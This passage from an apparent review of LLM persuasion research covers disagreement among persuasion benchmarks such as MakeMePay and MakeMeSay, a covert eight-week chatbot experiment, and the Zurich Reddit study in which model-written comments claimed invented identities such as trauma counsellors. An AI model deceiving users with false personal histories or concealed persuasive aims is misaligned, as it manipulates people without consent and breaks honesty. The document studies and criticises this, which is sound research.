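Automated tests that all measure persuasiveness should rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on 15 models. The tests included Bozdag and colleagues' conversations about subjective claims, a task in which the persuader argues for a factual error, and one in which it rewrites a text to make it more persuasive.

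Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave repeatable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). The researchers conclude that random error is unlikely to explain such weak agreement.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement between tests. Suppose one model succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts but refuses half the tasks, and another succeeds in 40 per cent and never refuses. If a refusal counts as a failure, the first scores 30 per cent and the second 40, although the first is more persuasive when it tries. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter, mostly because capable models declined to manipulate. Without refusals, the average correlation between tests would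 still have been only about 0.33.

The kind of task also seems to affect how well tests agree. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but most of them also gave higher scores to more capable models, which may be why they agreed. Tests of manipulation did not agree with these tests or with each other.

### OpenAI's tests and its Preparedness Framework

Two of the nine tests come from OpenAI. In MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from another model, and success is measured by the amount of money it obtains. In MakeMeSay, the persuader has to get the other model to say a secret codeword without that model noticing that this is the goal. A third OpenAI test, ChangeMyView, uses posts from the Reddit forum but still uses human judges, who rate how persuasive a model's reply is compared with replies that people wrote.

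None of these three tests measures a persuasive effect the way an experiment with a control group does. The ChangeMyView raters are not the people who held the opinion, so a reply can succeed without changing anyone's mind. A model can win MakeMeSay by steering a chat about boats towards the word "harbour", which takes planning and concealment but does not change a belief. MakeMePay most closely resembles a real harm, but its results depend on how easily the paying model is deceived, and a persuader can score badly by refusing to play a con artist. Kowal and colleagues describe MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and similar simulations as often narrow and artificial.

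OpenAI used such tests under its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks before it releases a model. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from that list. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The weak agreement between tests partly supports the decision. A framework of this kind needs a threshold that triggers extra safeguards, and a threshold is hard to justify when another reasonable test would rank the same models differently. But that is a reason to develop better tests. A company cannot learn from rules and investigations, before release, that a new model persuades better than the last one, as the later version of GPT-4o did in *Levers*. By the time of an investigation, some people may also have already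 changed their minds.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assess, and Google DeepMind now tests its models for it before deployment, according to Dementaviciute and colleagues. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google wrote in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier ones, but that there was no evidence it was more effective.

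Kowal and colleagues dispute how reassuring this is. The odds of changing someone's belief were on average about twice as high with Gemini 3 as with Gemini 2.5, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference was not statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more effective too. But the data are also compatible with no change, so the report is not a good reason for either confidence or alarm.

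### Where a model judge is enough

Model judges work well for questions that can be answered from the transcript, such as whether a model refused, whether it tried to persuade and how this changed between versions. People can easily check a sample of these verdicts. A simulated persuadee is less reliable, but it can help screen many versions of a persuader before people test the best few. El and Zou's trained sales pitches, for example, won about as often with people as with their simulated audience. Screening will still discard some good persuaders, especially those that rely on novelty, so researchers should also test a few randomly chosen versions on people.

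Comparisons between versions of a model are most reliable when the versions differ little, attempt the same task and refuse equally often, and when the result holds across several simulated persuadees that run on models from different developers. A ranking of unrelated models on one test is weak evidence of how they would do on another.

Only experiments with people can show how many points a persuader moves human opinion, whether the change lasts and whether it affects what people do. Such experiments are also needed to find out which features exploit human judges, since a model may not respond to assertiveness and may respond to something people ignore. On the most harmful subjects, researchers can measure how often a model tries to persuade but cannot ethically measure how often it would succeed. They have to estimate the success rate from experiments on less dangerous beliefs, and a simulated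 recruit's response is poor evidence of how a real person would respond.

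## Evidence from outside the survey

Nearly all the experiments with people described so far paid participants to have the conversation that was supposed to persuade them. Without payment, Ruth would be more likely to ask a chatbot for a recipe than to spend ten minutes arguing with it about speed limits. A model that persuades people in a survey may therefore have little influence outside it, and a few researchers have tried to find out whether that is the case.

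### A chatbot with a hidden side

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes the most direct test. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a model openly tried to persuade them.

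| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the standard deviation is 30 points, as assumed earlier, the overt conversation moved people by about 11 points on a 0–100 scale and the covert chatbot moved them by 1. Eleven points is close to what large survey experiments find, so these participants do not seem to have been unusually hard to persuade.

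The true covert effect could be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and first ratings predicted later ones as well as in the earlier calculations, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations either way. The covert effect would then be unlikely to be much above 0.09, a quarter of the overt effect.

### Why the gap is so wide

The covert chatbot could argue only when somebody mentioned the policy, and its average effect includes everyone who never did:

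average effect = share of people who met the arguments × effect on those people

The average effect of 0.034 standard deviations has two possible explanations. If a tenth of the participants raised the policy, the chatbot moved that tenth by 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as an overt conversation would have. If all of them raised it, covert persuasion hardly works. The average is the right number for estimating the risk from such a chatbot today, because it reflects how often the subject comes up when people use a chatbot as they please. It is a poor basis for predicting what would happen if people discussed politics with chatbots more often.

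People who did raise the subject may have encountered little persuasion. Someone who asks about a tax while filling in a form wants a figure, and a chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can add only a sentence or two of argument, while an overt persuader can make dozens of claims.

Arguments from the second week may also have lost some of their effect by the eighth. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *Levers* that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect fades at a steady rate that leaves 40 per cent after a month, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would together have about half their effect left at the end. Fading could therefore explain a twofold gap between a covert persuader and an overt conversation that has just ended, but not a tenfold one.

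Hiding the purpose of a conversation seems to make a model less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products to people who were choosing what to buy. When the products carried a "Sponsored" label and the researchers had told people to expect promotion, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored product, compared with 40.7 per cent when the researchers instead told the model to conceal its intent.

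*Just the Facts* reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by 9.1 points among people who knew that the model would try to persuade them. This was 1.8 points less than in the standard version, a difference that could easily be chance. A model that supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade also did about as well as the standard one. Only the version that could not use evidence was clearly worse. A covert persuader may therefore do badly mainly because it can present so few facts.

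The two groups also paid attention to different things. The overt group discussed the policy, while the covert group worked on its own tasks. Focusing on a task doesn't necessarily protect people from persuasion, since the biased writing assistant described earlier moved opinions while people concentrated on their essays. But the researchers had chosen the essay topics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion enforces exposure in this way and leaves aside whether people consider the outreach legitimate. Outside a study, people who object to the outreach can stop reading.

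Demand effects could inflate only the overt result, because people who do not notice a persuader cannot try to please it. De Quidt and colleagues' milder wording implies an error of 4 points. Subtracting that from the overt effect would leave about 7 points, still more than six times the covert effect.

Researchers could separate most of these causes by adding groups to the experiment. One group's chatbot could bring up the policy, which would raise exposure without making the persuasion overt. Another group could have the overt conversation in the first week and give its final ratings in the eighth.

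Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an overt persuasive conversation. His result is good evidence for this when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade someone. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot how to vote, since they start the conversation and want an answer.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

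An unmodified chatbot may also influence its users. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations. They took 40 requests for information or advice from Reddit forums about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. A language model then played users with 15 styles of response, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. The researchers ran the conversations with and without an instruction to persuade, for a total of 6,000.

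Without the instruction, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies the researchers examined contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques. The most common were appeals to logic, in 68.9 per cent of replies, and framing, in 34.3 per cent. In conversations about mental health, 53.1 per cent of replies offered encouragement. Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4 per cent contained at least one technique and 22.6 per cent appealed to logic. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and anecdotes.

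A measure that finds persuasion in 99.96 per cent of replies is probably too broad. It counts reasons, evidence and encouragement, which most people want when they ask for advice. Even a correct explanation of why stopping distance increases with speed could count as a logical appeal. Models also tend to write long replies, which are more likely to contain at least one technique. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was checked against examples prepared by human experts, and those experts agreed less on some techniques than on others.

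The audit therefore measures a loosely defined tendency and doesn't show that anybody's opinion changed. It still affects how to read the eight-week experiment. The control group's chatbot presumably also gave reasons and chose frames when the policy came up, so the 0.034 is what the hidden instruction added to any influence an ordinary chatbot already had. Frantzi and colleagues' study of feminism suggests that this influence is not always zero.

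### Hidden persuaders on Reddit

ChangeMyView's users argue without being paid. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted replies there written by language models. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's own summary, calls this the first large field experiment on how persuasive these models are.

A model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised one, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on replies that had previously succeeded on the forum.

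In each case, the models drafted 16 replies, and a model judge chose one through a knockout tournament. This is the selection method described in the section on training, with the judge's verdict as the score. A researcher checked the winning reply before one of the accounts posted it.

The measure of success was the forum's mark for a changed view, called a "delta":

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95 per cent interval |
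|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Fine-tuned on successful replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Written by human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The team concludes that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. The personalised replies were more persuasive than those of 99 per cent of the forum's regular users.

A delta has advantages over a survey rating. Authors did not know about the experiment, so they could not have been trying to please the researchers, and they gave their verdicts unprompted and in public. But an author can award a delta for one good point and keep most of the original opinion. In one discussion the team reproduces, the author gave a delta because a reply raised factors the author had previously ignored. The team also did not ask anyone months later whether the change had lasted.

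The comparison with human users is the weakest part, because the researchers randomised only the kind of model reply. They compared a reply chosen from 16 drafts with every direct reply that people had posted, including careless ones. They also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because the posts were later deleted. If none of those had led to a delta, and the three groups were of similar size, the models' average success rate would fall from about 15 per cent to under 7. That would still be more than twice the uncorrected human rate.

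The comparisons between the models' replies are more trustworthy. Personalisation made no detectable difference, which fits the very small effect in *Levers*. Replies from the model fine-tuned to imitate successful human replies received half as many deltas as those in the other two conditions, but those conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference.

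This success does not contradict the covert chatbot's failure, because the experiment removed payment but still used an audience that had asked for counterarguments.

### What the accounts claimed to be

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
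|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the author | 93.3% |
| Citing an outside source | 74.8% |
| Conceding or agreeing with something | 72.6% |
| Appealing to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to the identity of the author or some other group | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma | 42.9% |

Language models have no jobs or personal histories, so the claims in the last row were false. In one comment, the account claimed to belong to someone who worked in tech and had met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts. If Ruth had posted about speed limits, an account could have posed as a paramedic who had attended crashes on streets like hers, or just as easily as one whom low limits delayed on the way to patients. Inventing such experience is exploitation in the sense used here, and it may work well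 on a forum where people trust first-hand testimony.

Jaidka and Ahmed counted tactics without measuring their effect on deltas, so they cannot show how well the tactics worked. The released archive also does not record which model or condition produced a comment. Some of their other labels depend heavily on judgement, such as cues for the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They found these cues in 43.8 per cent of comments, but a vivid example can also be a fair one.

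The paper describes the experiment as discontinued, but its timeline shows that the posting ended before the public backlash. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users objected to the undisclosed automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. Reddit's chief legal officer called the team's actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The results appeared only in a draft, which the team took down.

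### What unknowing judges are owed

The Zurich team's university ethics committee had approved the experiment, and the team had planned to disclose it once it ended. The team argued for secrecy because paid participants who know they are being observed may behave differently. That is a reasonable criticism of survey experiments, but keeping the experiment secret did not require the model to pretend to be, for example, a trauma counsellor. The random comparison between kinds of reply would have worked just as well with honest replies. The invented personal histories also made the results less useful, since nobody can tell how many deltas were due to them.

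Asking for consent may reduce realism less than advocates of secrecy assume. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, although most participants believed the label. Telling people that a model is trying to persuade them made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts* and reduced persuasion by about a quarter in some other experiments. An error of that size matters, but it is much smaller than the tenfold gap Kalla found between covert persuasion in everyday use and an overt conversation.

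Researchers could therefore keep much of the realism by studying volunteers as they use a chatbot or forum as usual. The volunteers would agree beforehand that some replies over the next few months may come from a model with a hidden aim, but they would not be told which replies or what aim. On a forum, the moderators could announce this to everyone and let people opt out. This might make users suspicious of human replies too, but researchers could check whether those replies earned fewer deltas (awards for changing someone's view) than before. Volunteers may differ from people who would refuse, so some trade-off between realism and consent remains.

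People also deserve to be told the truth afterwards, early enough to act on it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* told participants which products had been sponsored, then let them reconsider whether to keep their choice or take cash. This debriefing lets people revisit a decision that someone influenced without their knowledge. It also tests whether they still endorse their choice after disclosure, which is evidence about exploitation. On ChangeMyView, people who had written posts learned the truth from the moderators' announcement, up to five months after a reply had changed their minds. Other users who had read the same exchanges may never have learned it.

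### The missing effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive effects found in studies have not visibly appeared in the world. If models can out-persuade the best humans, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use them, their influence should be apparent somewhere. He looks for it first in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. If those advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

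Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Covert foreign operations also had little reach. OpenAI's first report on them described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

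His explanation is that studies test "easy-mode persuasion", in which participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and trust the model by default. He adds that people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs strongly. That is doubtful, because many studies assign the issue at random after people have signed up.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had reached a similar view before the election. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The experiments support him more on attention than on settled views, since models shifted the views of even Trump and Harris supporters once they had agreed to talk. Simon also cites an estimate that, including the cost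 of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign, but it is modest if language models are supposed to be superhuman persuaders.

The midterms are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the money went on images and video, while the striking results in studies come from conversations. Many of the advertisements were also absurd. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one that showed Democrats in ancient Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. An election also has no control group, so nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

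The text messages are closer to the studies, but CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) notes that campaigns used them mainly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade. Suppose that all of them had tried to persuade, and that every voter who replied was as responsive as the people in Kalla's overt conversation. The effect among all targeted voters would be

1.7% × 21 percentage points ≈ 0.36 percentage points

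Polls that miss by four points could not reveal an effect of that size. The midterms are therefore consistent with models being very persuasive to the few people who listen to them, and also with models being hardly persuasive at all. They are evidence against the claim that models already sway elections on a large scale, but the studies make a different claim.

Some influence may also have escaped notice. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that some attempts may come to light much later, and that their targets have an incentive to keep quiet. Researchers also depend on social media companies for data and can see little of what happens in private messages. After the 2024 elections, an international panel could not trace the origin of 46 per cent of the AI-generated content it recorded, according to Hindustan Times' *Could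 AI tilt the outcome of elections?*. In the Reddit experiment, no user suggested in four months that a model might be writing the comments, according to the Zurich team.

This reply does not apply to every failure to find an effect. Kalla knew exactly who had used the covert persuader and compared them with people who had not, so poor detection cannot explain his small result.

Exposure could still grow. CNA reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements was only about $50,000 in 2024, and a Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 voters will be unable to tell them from ordinary ones. But how often people discuss politics with a chatbot probably matters more than how realistic the advertisements are. If a tenth of Kalla's participants raised the policy and the chatbot moved them by 0.34 standard deviations, the average effect would reach 0.17 once half of people raised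 it. If nearly all of them had already raised it, exposure could hardly grow. Counting the participants who ever mentioned the policy would be enough to distinguish these two forecasts.
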